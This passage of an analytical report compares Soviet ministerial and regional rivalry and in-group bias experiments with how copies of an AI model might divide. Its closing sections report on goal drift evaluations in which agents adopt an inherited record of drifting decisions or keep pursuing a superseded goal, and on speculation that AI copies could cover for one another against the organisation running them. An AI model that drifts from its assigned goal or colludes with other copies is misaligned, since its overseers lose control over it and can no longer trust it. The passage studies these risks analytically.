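The growth figures come from official yearbooks, which show industry growing by almost 10 percent a year. Western scholars estimate about 8 percent. Markevich and Zhuravskaya argue that the exaggeration does not affect their results, because Moscow had only the official figures when it judged its secretaries. This is a good defence of the career results but is less convincing for the growth results, because a secretary who hoped to be promoted for growth had a reason to exaggerate it. Nobody has produced independent figures for individual regions that would show how much secretaries did so.

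To measure how varied a region's economy was, they combined unpublished census results from 1959 with archival figures on industrial jobs in 1957, which gave them employment in 34 sectors. The index is

F = 1 − (s₁² + s₂² + … + s₃₄²),

where each *s* is one sector's share of the region's workers. A region with its workers spread evenly over ten sectors scores 0.90. The most diversified region scored 0.94 and the least diversified 0.78. A region would score about 0.78 if one sector employed 44 percent of its workers and fourteen others employed 4 percent each. The average was 0.91, and the standard deviation, which is a typical distance from the average, was 0.023.

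The index is only a rough guide to self-sufficiency. A region with a steelworks and a tractor plant looks diversified even if the steelworks makes rails and the tractor plant gets its steel from another region.

### Growth and promotion

Markevich and Zhuravskaya used regression to estimate how a secretary's career score changed with his region's growth, holding constant the region, the year, his age, his time in office and his political connections.

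Under the ministries, growth had no detectable link to career scores. Its coefficient was −0.09, with a standard error (a measure of how far chance could move an estimate) of 0.33. Under the councils the coefficient was higher by 1.12, with a standard error of 0.46, and a difference of that size would seldom arise by chance. Four extra points of growth, or one standard deviation, therefore raised the expected career score by about 0.045 more under the councils than under the ministries.

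Markevich and Zhuravskaya read this as adding about 5 percentage points to a secretary's chance of promotion, which would have doubled it, and taking about 5 points off his chance of demotion. That appears to count the effect twice. The expected score is the chance of promotion minus the chance of demotion, so the 0.045 has to cover both changes. If the effect was split evenly between them, the chance of promotion rose from about 5 percent to a little over 7 and the chance of demotion fell from about 6 percent to 4, which would still have mattered to an ambitious secretary.

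Connections mattered more than growth. A secretary who had previously worked with the country's leader scored 0.17 higher on average. Under the councils, a secretary would have needed about 15 extra points of growth in a year to gain as much. Only about one secretary in ten had such a connection.

The estimate for the years under ministries is too imprecise to rule out an effect of industrial growth on careers. Its margin of error includes an effect half as large as the one under the councils. Archival documents cited by Markevich and Zhuravskaya link several dismissals in 1954 and 1955, in regions such as Bryansk and Sverdlovsk, to poor results in farming as well as industry, which also suggests that industrial growth mattered. So Moscow probably gave industrial growth much more weight after 1957, but had not ignored it before.

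The regression also cannot show that Moscow judged secretaries against one another, and a secretary has reason to sabotage a neighbour only if it did. Because the regression allows for the year, it measures each region's growth against that year's average. The coefficient would be positive whether Moscow promoted the secretaries whose regions grew fastest or held each secretary to a fixed standard. Markevich and Zhuravskaya also replaced growth with the region's rank in growth and got a similar but weaker result. Growth and rank are too closely related for this test to settle the question.

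### The growth equation

To find out which regions did better under the councils, Markevich and Zhuravskaya estimated the equation

Y(i,t) = α·F(i)·R(t) + φ(i) + τ(t) + μ(g)·t + γ·P(i,t) + δ·X(i,t) + ε(i,t).

Y is industrial growth in region *i* in year *t*. F is the region's diversification index, and R is 1 from 1958 to 1964 and 0 in other years. φ stands for permanent differences between regions, and τ for whatever affected the whole country in a given year. μ is a separate growth trend for each of eight large parts of Russia, such as the Urals or the Far East. P and X cover the secretary's connections and personal characteristics and the region's population, and ε is what the equation leaves unexplained.

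The main coefficient, α, measures how much more a region's growth rose under the councils, or how much less it fell, for each extra unit of diversification. The estimate was 0.18, with a standard error of 0.07. No two regions differed by close to a whole unit, so Markevich and Zhuravskaya express the effect in standard deviations. A region one standard deviation more diversified than another gained on it by about half a percentage point of growth a year under the councils, or 3.2 points over the whole reform. (The rounded figures, 0.18 × 0.023, give slightly less, about 0.4 a year.) The difference between the most and least diversified regions would have been nearly 3 points a year.

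Half a point is small, since growth typically varied by 4 points, and the margin of error runs from about 0.1 to 0.7. But the result held up when Markevich and Zhuravskaya dropped any single region, left out the personal controls, or allowed for farm results in the years with that data.

The equation shows that diversified regions gained relative to specialised ones. It cannot show whether either group did better or worse than it would have under ministries, because the year terms absorb everything that affected the whole country, including the reform's average effect. To estimate that average, Markevich and Zhuravskaya replaced the year terms with steady trends. They found that the reform made almost no difference to a region of average diversification, raised growth in the most diversified 45 percent of regions, and lowered it in the rest. They advise caution about these figures, because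 anything else that pushed growth off its trend between 1958 and 1964 would count as an effect of the reform.

### Secretaries who had been to the same school

Many first secretaries had attended the Higher Party School in Moscow, most of them in the late 1940s and early 1950s. Its courses were mainly ideological, and Markevich and Zhuravskaya doubt that anyone learned much about management there, but the students got to know one another. If secretaries' refusal to cooperate caused localism, it should have done less harm among former classmates, who could settle things with each other.

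Markevich and Zhuravskaya estimated α separately for the two groups of secretaries. For those who had not attended the school it was 0.16, with a standard error of 0.07, which indicates a clear penalty for specialised regions. For those who had attended it was 0.11, with a standard error of 0.21, so the penalty could be zero or as much as about three times the other group's. The difference between the groups is not statistically significant, and they call the evidence "merely suggestive".

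They also found that regions of average diversification grew about a percentage point a year faster under the councils if their secretary had attended the school. This evidence is somewhat stronger, but it does not show that friendship was the reason, because the party may have sent its more promising men there. The data also record whether a secretary attended but not whether his neighbours did, and a secretary whose neighbours had all trained elsewhere would have had no classmates among them to call on.

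### The reform's effect on the whole economy

An earlier working paper by the same two economists, *Career Concerns in a Political Hierarchy* (2009), stated more bluntly that stronger career incentives had not produced faster industrial growth on average. Only two groups of secretaries did better, those with good connections to their neighbours and those Moscow appointed during the reform. The paper suggests that the appointees were better at learning the new rules, but their results might also mean that Khrushchev picked abler men. The finding about appointees does not appear in the 2011 study.

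In both versions, dividing the regional party organisations in late 1962 was harmful. In the 2011 study, industrial growth was 2.6 points a year lower in regions with a divided party, a far larger difference than one standard deviation of diversification made. If the division is not accounted for, the councils appear to have slowed growth slightly in the average region. So some of the apparent failure of regional management may have resulted from the separate decision to divide the party.

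Toumanoff (1987) looked for the reform's effect in national figures by fitting production functions, equations that relate output to labour and capital, to annual data from 1950 onwards. Growth did not change significantly when the councils were created, but it slowed significantly after the ministries returned. The timing does not prove that the ministries caused the slowdown, because many other things changed in the decades after 1965 and a national series has only one observation a year.

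Vinokurov and Guryanov (2025), in *Macroeconomic consequences of Khrushchev's economic reforms*, compared Soviet output per head with that of a "synthetic" country, a weighted mix of real ones chosen to resemble the Soviet Union. They based the weights on estimates for six dates from the year 1 to 1820, to avoid fitting the mix to the period they were studying. The mix was roughly two-thirds Japan and one-third Norway. Soviet output per head stayed close to that of the mix in the first years after the Second World War.

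In their preferred estimate, the creation of the councils in 1957 made no significant difference, but from 1963 Soviet output per head was about 12 percent below what the mix predicted, with a margin of error from 3 to 20.5 percent. The Soviet economy never made up the loss. Vinokurov and Guryanov attribute it to Moscow's retreat from decentralisation rather than to the reform itself. At the end of 1962 Moscow enlarged the councils and set up state committees much like the old ministries.

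There are several reasons to doubt this. Estimates of income in the year 1 are largely guesswork, and the series Vinokurov and Guryanov used gives Norway, Japan and the later Soviet territory exactly the same figure. The mix is two-thirds Japan, so a gap that opened in the 1960s may owe as much to Japan's postwar boom as to Soviet failure. The finding about 1957 is not stable either. When they analysed the gap between Soviet output and the mix directly, they found a significant drop of about 11 percent from 1957 as well. They also allow that the decline may have begun in 1959.

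Even if there was a break in 1963, it has too many possible causes to be attributed to any one of them. Khrushchev enlarged the councils and divided the party within a few months of each other, and the Soviet Union had a grain crisis in 1963. A poor harvest might explain a bad year but not a permanent loss. Dividing the party explains only part of the loss, since two years of growth 2.6 percentage points slower would have left industrial output about 5 percent lower in the regions affected, and industry was only part of the economy.

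As further evidence, Vinokurov and Guryanov note that from 1963 the Soviet capital stock grew more slowly than that of the mix. They infer that officials in Moscow chose investments less well than the regions had. But their Soviet figures leave out farming, among other things, while those for Japan and Norway cover the whole economy. Capital can also grow slowly for reasons other than bad choices.

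None of these studies found that the councils raised national growth, and the evidence that they lowered it is weak. The best-supported effect of the reform is the difference between regions, and its cause is still unsettled.

### Why specialised regions may have fallen behind

Markevich and Zhuravskaya attribute the difference to rivalry between secretaries, to which specialised regions were most exposed because they needed the most from outside. The data cover growth, careers and jobs, but not hostile acts such as one region failing to deliver goods to another. The evidence that regions harmed each other comes from documents, such as those on Tataria's refusal to cooperate over the oil fields.

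The same difference could have arisen without any ill will. Suppose a diversified region gets a tenth of its supplies from other regions and a specialised one gets half. If the upheaval of 1957 delays one in ten deliveries between regions, the diversified region is short of 1 percent of its supplies and the specialised one of 5 percent. The specialised region's factories then miss their targets because the new borders cut across their old supply routes. A secretary who served his own factories first would have had the same effect on a neighbouring region.

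The results for the Higher Party School are consistent with both rivalry and confusion. Classmates might have refrained from harming each other, but they might also have been better at resolving confusion because they knew whom to contact. A better test would use deliveries between pairs of regions. If rivalry was the cause, deliveries to a region whose secretary was a close competitor for promotion should have fallen more than deliveries to a region whose secretary posed no threat, whereas confusion should have reduced both by about the same amount.

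A new seven-year plan, which began in 1959 and overlapped with most of the reform, is another possible explanation. If it directed investment to industries more common in diversified regions, those regions would have grown faster whoever managed them.

The study also does not show which part of the reform did the damage, because the borders and the rewards changed together. The data include no years in which regions ran industry but secretaries had nothing to gain from its growth, and none in which ministries ran industry but Moscow promoted secretaries for its growth. The study therefore supports the claim about "structure alone" only if "structure" includes rewards.

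The enlargement of the councils after September 1962 came closest to changing only the borders. If borders had been the problem, a specialised region that now shared a council with its suppliers should have recovered. The party was not divided in 30 of the 73 regions that existed in 1963 and 1964, so their figures might show such a recovery. But most of them were farming regions or autonomous republics, they had only two years under the larger councils, and Markevich and Zhuravskaya do not report separate estimates for them.

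## Experiments on whether belonging to a unit changes what people want

A Soviet minister's career depended partly on his ministry's results, so the historical record cannot show whether he would have favoured his branch with nothing to gain by it. Experimenters can remove most of that incentive. They have looked at whether people who belong to a unit notice little outside it, and whether they come to care more about its members than about anyone else.

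### What a sales manager notices

In *Organizations* (1958), the American theorists James March and Herbert Simon described how people come to identify with a sub-goal, the piece of the organisation's purpose that their own unit handles. Nobody can attend to everything, so an organisation divides its purpose into pieces that one person or department can manage. Jonaityte and Warglien explain in *Attention and Organizations* that this works because it reduces the number of things each person has to watch. But an official who looks after castings reads reports about castings and spends his day with others who do the same work. Most of what he hears confirms that castings matter, and he easily explains away the rest. In time, without deciding to, he judges every proposal by its effect on castings.

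Selective news can mislead a loyal minister even if every report he gets is true. Suppose a foundry delivers 90 of every 100 orders. The minister's staff tell him about all ten failures, because a missing shipment stops an assembly line, but mention only 30 of the deliveries. He hears of 40 orders, ten of which failed, and concludes that the chance of delivery is 0.75. In the earlier castings example, a loyal minister should order from outside whenever that chance is above 0.83. Because his estimate is lower, this minister builds his own foundry, at a loss to the country of 20 per machine, though he still wants what is best for it.

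Simon and DeWitt Dearborn tested the idea on executives in 1958. According to Decide and Conquer's *I'll See It When I Believe It*, they gave 23 middle-level managers a long description of a steel company's operations and asked which problem a new president should deal with first. Six of the managers worked in sales, five in production, four in accounting and eight in other jobs. Sales was the most important problem for 83 percent of the sales executives (five of six) but only 29 percent of the others (five of 17). If department made no difference, a gap at least that wide in favour of sales would occur by chance about 3 or 4 percent of the time.

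The managers were reading about a company in an exercise, so a sales executive gained no staff or budget by naming sales. That makes the study more useful here than most evidence about real departments. But Dearborn and Simon did not assign anyone to a department. People who already think selling is what matters in business may go into sales, and firms may promote those who think so. The answers also do not show who was mistaken. The steel company may really have had a sales problem, which the sales executives recognised because they knew the subject and most of the others missed.

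Walsh (1988), in *Selectivity And Selective Perception*, repeated the test with a different procedure and found little sign that managers mainly noticed the problems of their own field. Beyer, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (1997), in *The selective perception of managers revisited*, replicated both studies to find out why they disagreed. They concluded that the difference came from the procedures, because managers noticed a wider range of problems when the experimenter encouraged them to name more. The links between managers' experience and the problems they noticed were mostly negative, so experience seems to have made managers overlook things more than it drew them to their own field.

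The results of the three studies fit together reasonably well if a manager's background affects what he thinks of first but does not stop him from seeing further when asked. A Soviet ministry's petition to Gosplan was usually about its own output and supplies, which is closer to Dearborn and Simon's single question than to a request for a long list. Gosplan could have asked each minister what the other ministries would lose under his proposals, and on this evidence a loyal minister could have given some answer. Beyer and colleagues' result makes this seem less likely for a minister who had a reason not to look.

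### Groups with almost nothing in common

Henri Tajfel, a social psychologist at the University of Bristol, avoided the problem of self-selection by creating the groups himself. In *Social categorization and intergroup behaviour*, Tajfel, Billig and colleagues (1971) tested whether people would favour their own group when neither self-interest nor existing hostility could explain it. Sánchez-Zavala, Corral Frías and Lucas describe the procedure in *Minimal Group Effect*. Teenagers guessed how many dots were on a screen, or said whether they preferred paintings by Klee or Kandinsky. The experimenters then assigned them to groups at random, but privately told each one that his group was based on his answers. Nobody knew who else was in his group. The participants in the first study were 64 schoolboys who already knew one another, according to Age of the Sage's *Henri Tajfel, experiments*.

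Each boy then divided money between two others by choosing from a table of fixed pairs of payments. He knew little more about them than which group they were in, and he could not award any money to himself. An invented table with three options shows how his choice revealed what he wanted.

| Option | Boy in own group gets | Boy in other group gets | Total | Own group's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
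| A | 8 | 3 | 11 | 5 |
| B | 12 | 12 | 24 | 0 |
| C | 16 | 21 | 37 | −5 |

A boy who wants the most money for everyone or for his own group picks C. Only a boy who cares about his group being ahead picks A, which gives both recipients less than C. Tajfel and colleagues found that the total payout had no significant effect on the boys' choices. The amount going to their own group did, but the clearest influence was the wish to widen their group's lead, even when that meant less money for the group.

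Choosing option A is the same kind of act as withholding castings that one's own region cannot use. The regional chief withheld them because Moscow compared him with his neighbour, but Tajfel's boys chose option A without any such incentive. This is the best evidence that division alone can turn people against a common interest, and psychologists have since tested the finding in many ways.

Pechar and Kranton (2017), in *Moderators of Intergroup Discrimination in the Minimal Group Paradigm*, reviewed 84 minimal group experiments from 1970 to 2015. People discriminated more when experimenters made them identify more strongly with their group, for example by letting them choose it or by tying its members' payments together. Reminders of loyalty or competition also increased discrimination, while reminders of equality reduced it, and some people did not discriminate at all. Letting members of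 a group talk and settle on a norm first did not increase discrimination, which is weak evidence that discussion within a ministry may not increase it either. Pechar and Kranton recorded whether each factor mattered but not by how much, and most of the participants were white, middle-class students in Western countries.

Researchers also disagree about whether the boys had nothing at stake. A boy might favour his own group because he expects its other members to favour him in return. Pechar and Kranton cite one experiment that supports this explanation and another that contradicts it. If it is right, the boys in Tajfel's experiment were exchanging favours, and the experiment is closer to a case of own-unit rewards than it appears.

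Deschrijver and Ramsey (2025) question whether people must be divided into groups before they treat each other unequally. In Tajfel's experiments, boys in the same group also appeared to have given the same answer about dots or paintings, so Ramsey argues in *Group bias and discrimination* that the design mixes up group membership with similarity between two individuals. When Deschrijver and Ramsey removed the groups in *Unequal resource division occurs in the absence of group division and identity*, people still divided resources unequally. Even a different coin-flip result was enough, according to Open Forum's *Heads or tails we hate you*, though Deschrijver calls the practical implications "highly speculative" there. For an organisation, this would mean that a ministry's name and offices matter less than the difference between its officials' work and outsiders' work.

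*Manufacturing Pessimism* (2026) makes the broader criticism that Tajfel's participants could not divide the money by merit, need or past dealings, because they knew nothing about the recipients except their group label. They probably realised that the label was the point of the experiment and may have done what they thought the experimenters wanted. A Soviet official deciding where to send castings knew a good deal about who needed them and had rules to follow.

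The finding extends beyond British schoolboys. Rahal and Schulze Spüntrup (2025), in *Cognitive processes of ingroup favoritism across 20 countries*, had 1,850 people choose between keeping more money and giving up a little so that another person would gain a lot. The odds of the generous choice were 4.57 times as high when that person was in their own group. At those odds, someone who was generous to an outsider one time in five would be generous to a fellow member slightly more than half the time. The favouritism appeared in all 20 countries and was greater where government was less effective.

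These were not quite minimal groups, though, because each participant first competed against a member of the other group for a bonus. The experimenters added this contest to make the groups matter more. The large effect therefore comes from division and rivalry together, and the same combination makes the 1957 reform hard to interpret. The study also found that the most generous participants discriminated more between the groups than selfish ones did. A kind and public-spirited official may therefore favour his own branch at least as much as a selfish one does.

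Most of these experiments used two groups, which may make people think of a contest. Hartstone and Augoustinos (1995), in *The minimal group paradigm*, used three and found no significant bias. In Sachdev's *Power and Status in Majority-Minority Relations*, a thesis on groups of unequal size and strength, discrimination disappeared when a group had little or no power over the outcome. *Conflicting identities and cooperation between groups* comes closer to working life, because its participants belonged to different centres of a real mentoring programme. They played a game in which each person could cooperate with a partner or take advantage of them, once with someone from their own centre and once with someone from another. Sixty-eight percent made the same choice both times, 16 percent cooperated more with their own centre and 16 percent with the other, and on average there was no favouritism.

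### When competition came first

Much more was at stake in Muzafer Sherif's experiment at Robbers Cave, a state park in Oklahoma. According to Simply Psychology's *Robbers Cave Experiment*, the participants were 22 boys aged 11 and 12, strangers from similar families, who thought they were at an ordinary summer camp. The researchers first let two groups form separately, each with its own leaders and customs, then set them against each other in contests that only one could win (Sherif, Harvey and colleagues, 1961, *Intergroup Conflict and Cooperation*).

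The boys in each group insulted the other group and committed hostile acts against it. They also overestimated their own group's performance and underestimated the other's, so the competition had distorted their judgement as well as their feelings. Each group became more united during the conflict. When one group's leader did not do his part in the contests, the boys replaced him, and those who performed well for the group gained status. A ministry might similarly promote the officials who fought hardest to get it metal, even if most of its staff had no strong feelings about other ministries.

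Sherif and colleagues then tried to end the hostility. They had the groups eat, watch a film and let off fireworks together, but the boys used these occasions for more insults. The researchers then gave them a series of problems that both groups badly wanted to solve and neither could solve alone. At first the boys cooperated on a problem and then went back to quarrelling. The friction faded only after several of these tasks, over a stage that Simply Psychology puts at six or seven days.

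Tajfel and Turner (1979), in *An Integrative Theory of Intergroup Conflict*, accept that a real conflict of interests produces hostility, but they argue from the minimal-group experiments that discrimination can occur without one. Sherif's camp experiment could not test this, because he had no pair of groups that lived side by side without competing. The two lines of work do suggest a difference of degree, since Tajfel's boys gave slightly less money to members of the other group, whereas Sherif's boys fought.

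The common tasks at Robbers Cave reconciled the boys because neither group could succeed without the other. The national plan lacked this feature. The foundry in the castings example could fulfil its corrected plan while the tractor plant went short, and each ministry could fulfil its own plan without finishing the Odessa waterworks. The Second World War came closer to providing a goal that nobody could ignore. During the war some regions pooled the ministries' resources, but by Glebovsky's account factories also learned to make their own bolts.

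### What carries over to ministries

Of the two effects, narrowed attention probably carries over better to Soviet ministries. Dearborn and Simon found it in working managers, and a minister spent years among people who talked about a single branch, rather than one afternoon in an experiment. Later retests suggest that the effect is weaker than the original study implied and that the right questions can widen a manager's view. Narrowed attention would help explain in-house supply, because a minister who hears mainly about failed deliveries will overestimate how often deliveries fail. It explains the Volga pollution less well, because the pollution continued after the agencies' warnings.

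Favouritism towards one's own group is a less certain explanation. The evidence from three groups and from the mentoring centres suggests that bias may shrink when there is no single obvious rival, and the Soviet economy had dozens of ministries and then 105 councils. Tataria and Bashkiria, which shared oil fields, were closer to Tajfel's two-group arrangement, but Tataria's refusal to cooperate would look the same whether its leaders wanted to beat Bashkiria as an end in itself or to win promotion.

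Complaints of localism came so soon after the 1957 reform that the gradual identification March and Simon describe is unlikely to have caused them. The timing is consistent with the favouritism in Tajfel's experiments, which appeared as soon as the boys were given group labels.

None of the experiments lasted long enough to show what happens over a career. Loyalty to a branch might deepen over twenty years, or it might fade as officials moved between ministries. The stakes in Tajfel's choices were tiny, and no one has shown that people would keep favouring their group if doing so lost them a promotion. Rewarding officials for their own unit's results therefore remains the stronger explanation for decades of costly behaviour, though narrowed attention may have made that behaviour seem reasonable to them.

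Favouritism in these studies depends on people's feelings about who is like them, whereas narrowed attention requires only an assigned task and partial information. An AI agent that gives too much weight to its role also has an assigned task and partial information.

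## Whether copies of one AI model would divide in the same way

Much of what divided Soviet officials has no obvious counterpart among copies of an AI model. A copy has no career to protect, no home town and no friends who want jobs, and it has the same weights as every other copy. Several writers have therefore expected organisations of copies to be much more united than organisations of people.

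### The case for unity

Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, discussed emulations, hypothetical programs that would imitate a particular person's brain closely enough to do that person's work. Every copy of a saved emulation would start with the same motives and loyalties. The owner could put copies through staged situations and inspect their software before trusting them. Shulman argued that competition would favour "superorganisms", groups of related emulations whose members would each accept deletion to serve the group's aims. An owner could save a worker's state at its most productive moment, copy it for an hour's task, then delete the copy and use a fresh one for the next task. Emulations that wanted to survive would resist this, so those that accepted it could do the same work more cheaply and would come to dominate the market.

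Shulman allowed that different experiences might change the copies' values, so he proposed replacing each copy after a short period with a new one from the same saved state. A bureaucracy run this way would stay uniform because no copy would work long enough to change.

Patel (2025), in *What fully automated firms will look like*, applies a similar argument to companies run by future AI systems that can do almost any job a person can. He imagines copies of an AI version of Google's chief executive replacing all 30,000 of its middle managers. He writes that such a firm would have no principal-agent problem, the economists' term for the trouble that arises when employees pursue something other than their employer's interest. He also expects copies to pass each other their internal representations directly, which would leave almost no room for misunderstanding. He is only 25 percent sure that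 his sketch is roughly right.

If copies had no principal-agent problem, they would have no private interests, and perfect communication would remove much of the division of information. The claim about communication is harder to accept, because today's copies mostly send each other text and each can take in only a limited amount at once. A copy of the chief executive assigned to run data centres would still get a summary of everything else.

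Patel's own sketch also brings some of the division back. He expects most copies to be highly specialised, such as a data-centre operator who knows every component in depth. He also thinks a very large firm would need an outside measure of success, and asks whether it might run an evolutionary process among its departments, giving more capital and computing power to those that perform well. Copies in those departments would then depend on their own unit's results, as Soviet officials did.

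### What it costs to keep copies alike

In *Shulman On Superorgs*, the economist Robin Hanson agreed with Shulman that creatures with shared values coordinate better, but perhaps not by much, since even those with perfectly matched values can coordinate quite poorly. (In team theory, for example, loyal members make mistakes because each knows only part of the picture.) Hanson also noticed that successful systems share values strongly on a small scale, within one organism or one firm, and much less across a species or a nation.

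He objects to constant replacement because copies adapt to their tasks, and there may be no easy way to merge what they have learned into one mind that could be copied again. The copy that is best on average may be much worse at each job than a specialist.

If a copy needs two hours to learn the state of a foundry's furnaces and orders, and its owner deletes it after eight, it spends a quarter of its time learning. Shulman suggests avoiding this by saving the copy again once it has learned and making later copies from that version. But if the owner does this for both a foundry and a tractor department, each version will contain more of its own department's experience every time he saves it. Soviet leaders faced a similar trade-off between small ministries, whose chiefs knew their factories, and large ones, whose chiefs had a wider view.

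In *The Age of Em*, Hanson (2016) later worked out in detail what a society of emulations might be like, and expected both unity and division. He calls all the copies of one person a "clan" and predicts that its members will trust one another more than people now trust their families or identical twins. He expects clans to protect that unity by avoiding having members argue or compete. But he also expects that most emulations, secure in their clan, will identify mainly with their own job and team, and that newly copied teams will quickly develop separate cultures.

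These predictions concern copies of people, who would keep whatever made Tajfel's schoolboys favour their own group. A language model is not a copy of a person, but it learns from text that people wrote, and how many of their habits of loyalty it picks up is an open question.

Hanson also expects clan nepotism to be a worse problem than family nepotism is now. Copies in two departments might cover for each other at the organisation's expense, as Soviet factories and their building contractors colluded to inflate costs. So even if copies stayed united, they might not be loyal to the organisation that runs them.

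### Goals that mention "me"

Exact copies of a goal can conflict if the goal contains a term such as "me", "here" or "my task", because the term refers to something different for each copy that has the goal. Philosophers call such terms indexicals. For example, two copies of a selfish man will fight over a banknote because each wants himself to be rich, but two copies of a man who wants his city to have a theatre will not fight over the theatre.

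When copies of an AI model have different tasks, an instruction such as "complete your task" gives them different goals. Suppose that two copies manage a tractor plant and a pump factory, which share 100 tons of metal. The tractor plant can use up to 60 tons and makes 3 units of value from each. The pump factory can use up to 80 tons and makes 2 units from each. If both copies have the goal of raising total value, they agree to send 60 tons to the tractor plant and 40 to the pump factory, which gives 260 units. If each has the goal of raising "my factory's output", they ask for 140 tons between them. If the pump factory gets all 80 tons it asks for, the tractor plant gets only 20 and total value falls to 220. The copies have the same weights in both cases, and each would have made the other's demand if the developer had swapped their assignments.

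Shulman has a partial answer. Someone who cares only about her own future selves, and is about to become two people, cares equally about both. She will therefore want each to care about the other, and has reason to train that attitude into them. This works only if somebody does it before the split, and a developer may undo it by then giving each copy a separate target.

It is also unclear what "me" refers to for an AI model. *The Pando Problem* (Kulveit, 2025) is named after a grove in Utah of about 47,000 genetically identical aspen trees that grow from one root system, which a botanist could count as one organism or as 47,000. "An AI" could similarly mean a single conversation, everything that runs on one set of weights, a family of successive models, or a character that one set of weights produces and another could learn to imitate. A copy that treats only its own conversation as itself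 would be a rival for metal to the copy in the next department, while a copy that treats the whole model as itself would count that department's success as its own.

Kulveit thinks people who picture an AI as a person may credit it with steadier goals than it has, because its behaviour depends heavily on context. They may also overlook unplanned cooperation, since systems with similar training may act alike without communicating. He suggests trying to make your right hand fence against your left with toothpicks. A real fight is hard to arrange because you know what both hands are about to do. Copies of a model in separate departments can predict each other's habits that well, but they lack each other's latest information, so they are easier to set against each other than two hands are.

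The post *Different senses in which two AIs can be “the same”* distinguishes kinds of sameness that people often confuse. Two copies can have the same weights but different contexts, stores of notes or training rewards. A developer might have two copies of a model each solve half of a mathematics problem and reward both for the combined answer. Or one model might play red, blue and green in a game, with each colour's moves trained on that colour's score. This training encourages red moves to help other red moves but does not directly encourage them to help green, although the same weights produce every move.

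### The four causes applied to copies

Private interests are the weakest of the four possible causes here. A language model has no use for a stadium or a larger flat. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, raise the possibility that an agent interprets an ambiguous instruction to suit its existing preferences. But all the copies would share a preference that comes from the weights. It might set them against their owners, but it would give the foundry's copies no reason to quarrel with the tractor plant's. Patel also expects the conflict to shift towards one between AI managers who know everything about the firm and shareholders who know almost nothing.

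Dividing tasks and information should affect copies much as it affects people. A copy that hears about every missing shipment and few of the successful ones will underestimate how often deliveries arrive. Having the same weights as the other copies doesn't prevent this, because any copy given the same reports would make the same estimate. Developers have a remedy that Gosplan lacked, since they can easily give a copy the other department's files and ask it to decide again. Clearing a copy's context also removes any mistake that exists only there.

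Copies of a model can also face unreliable supply. A copy that sometimes gets wrong or late work from another copy may do the work itself, and even a perfectly loyal copy would do so whenever the risk justified the extra work. But a Soviet ministry's own workshop was useful because its failures had different causes from those of the outside foundry. Copies share the same weights, so one that redoes another's work may well repeat its mistake, and duplication will often be less worthwhile than it was for the ministries.

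Copies might also be able to coordinate where loyal ministers could not. In the castings example, once all the ministers had built their own foundries, none could improve matters by being the only one to order castings. With those figures, the country gains if just over two-ninths of them switch together, but a minister would have to persuade the others to join him. A copy that knows the others reason as it does might treat its own decision as theirs too, and order. Kulveit describes this kind of coordination, in which a system's expectations about similar systems become a reason to act the same way. It works only if the copies' situations are alike enough for their reasoning to match. It can also preserve a bad habit, because copies that expect one another to pad their requests will all pad.

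Rewarding each unit for its own results affects copies of a model differently from Soviet ministers. A minister kept his foundry running because he feared a reprimand, but a copy with fixed weights need not gain anything from a good score at the time. The score matters mainly in training, where it changes the model's weights and so the behaviour of every copy. If a developer trains a model in separate departments and scores each on its own results, the model can learn to favour whichever department its instructions place it in. One set of weights could then contain every department's bias. The post on sameness gives a similar example, in which a model gets one kind of training when it writes code and another when it criticises code. The post suggests it could be useful to think of these as two agents, but expresses uncertainty about how important this sort of difference is.

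Developers have a practical reason to score copies separately. Suppose that 100 copies work on one project and luck affects each copy's output equally and independently. If the developer rewards each copy for its own output, only that copy's luck obscures the effect of a good decision. If the developer rewards them all for the total, the luck of all 100 copies obscures it, and seeing it as clearly takes roughly 100 times as many trials. The post notes that in general a joint reward teaches more slowly, but that a developer may have to use one if he can't work out which copy deserves the credit. Moscow had a similar reason to judge each official on his own unit.

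Training on a joint result could make copies less likely to divide. One reader of Kulveit's essay argued that a model which learns to split large tasks among instances of itself will do better if each instance behaves as part of a larger agent. Copies with that habit might keep cooperating even when a developer gives them opposed roles. This is plausible, but only if the developer rewarded performance on the whole task.

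Selection can have the same effect as rewarding copies for their own unit's results, even if no copy cares about its score. If a firm gives more computing power to the departments with the best results, departments whose instructions and saved versions happen to favour hoarding may grow while others shrink. After enough rounds, most of the firm's copies would be hoarders, although none had changed its aims.

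### Steady agents and inherited records

Goal drift is an agent's gradual departure from the goal its developers gave it. Arike and colleagues (2025) tested for it in *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, using a simulated share portfolio. The agent was instructed at the start either to maximise profit or to minimise emissions, goals that the simulation made incompatible. News and messages then pushed it towards the other goal. Several models drifted, and Arike and colleagues identified pattern-matching, the tendency to continue patterns in the preceding text, as a major source of the drift.

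Menon and colleagues repeated the test with newer models, mostly from 2025. Their drift score runs from 0 to 1. An agent with 80 percent of its money in shares that serve the assigned goal and 20 percent in others scores 0.2. Every model except GPT-4o-mini, which is older and weaker, stayed at about zero over 30 steps. The researchers then gave the newer models GPT-4o-mini's record of drifting decisions from those 30 steps and had them continue for ten more. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash adopted the drift and generally added to it. The versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash that reason at length before answering usually identified the right goal but had trouble acting on it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini kept to the goal consistently.

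So the same weights behaved well with a clean record and badly with a poor one. This is a problem for Shulman's safeguard, because replacing a worker with a fresh copy removes the old worker's drift only if the new copy does not read the old one's files. A foundry could hardly run if every new manager started without those files. A new Soviet minister also inherited his ministry's files, but he had staff who could explain why things were done as they were.

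In another test, Menon and colleagues told agents to cut emissions as a step towards profit until they passed a set threshold, then return to maximising profit. This is close to sub-unit goal drift, because the agent has to remember that its present task is only a means. The newer models consistently recognised when to switch back. When they took over GPT-4o-mini's record, however, most showed some drift, and more if the emissions phase had lasted 32 steps than if it had lasted 16. After the longer phase, only GPT-5.1 reliably returned to zero drift within ten steps. The others put new money into profitable shares but failed to sell the environmental ones they already held. The longer phase may have left them with more to sell, so this is weak evidence that drift increases with time spent on a task.

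In the test most relevant to copies, Menon and colleagues used the same model throughout. An agent spent 15 steps maximising profit, and then they rewrote its opening instruction to demand low emissions but left the record of its earlier steps in place. The GPT and Gemini models switched to the new goal at once. The standard versions of Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing the old one, like an official who is moved from the coal ministry to the oil ministry with all his coal papers and goes on promoting coal. The reasoning version of Sonnet usually switched.

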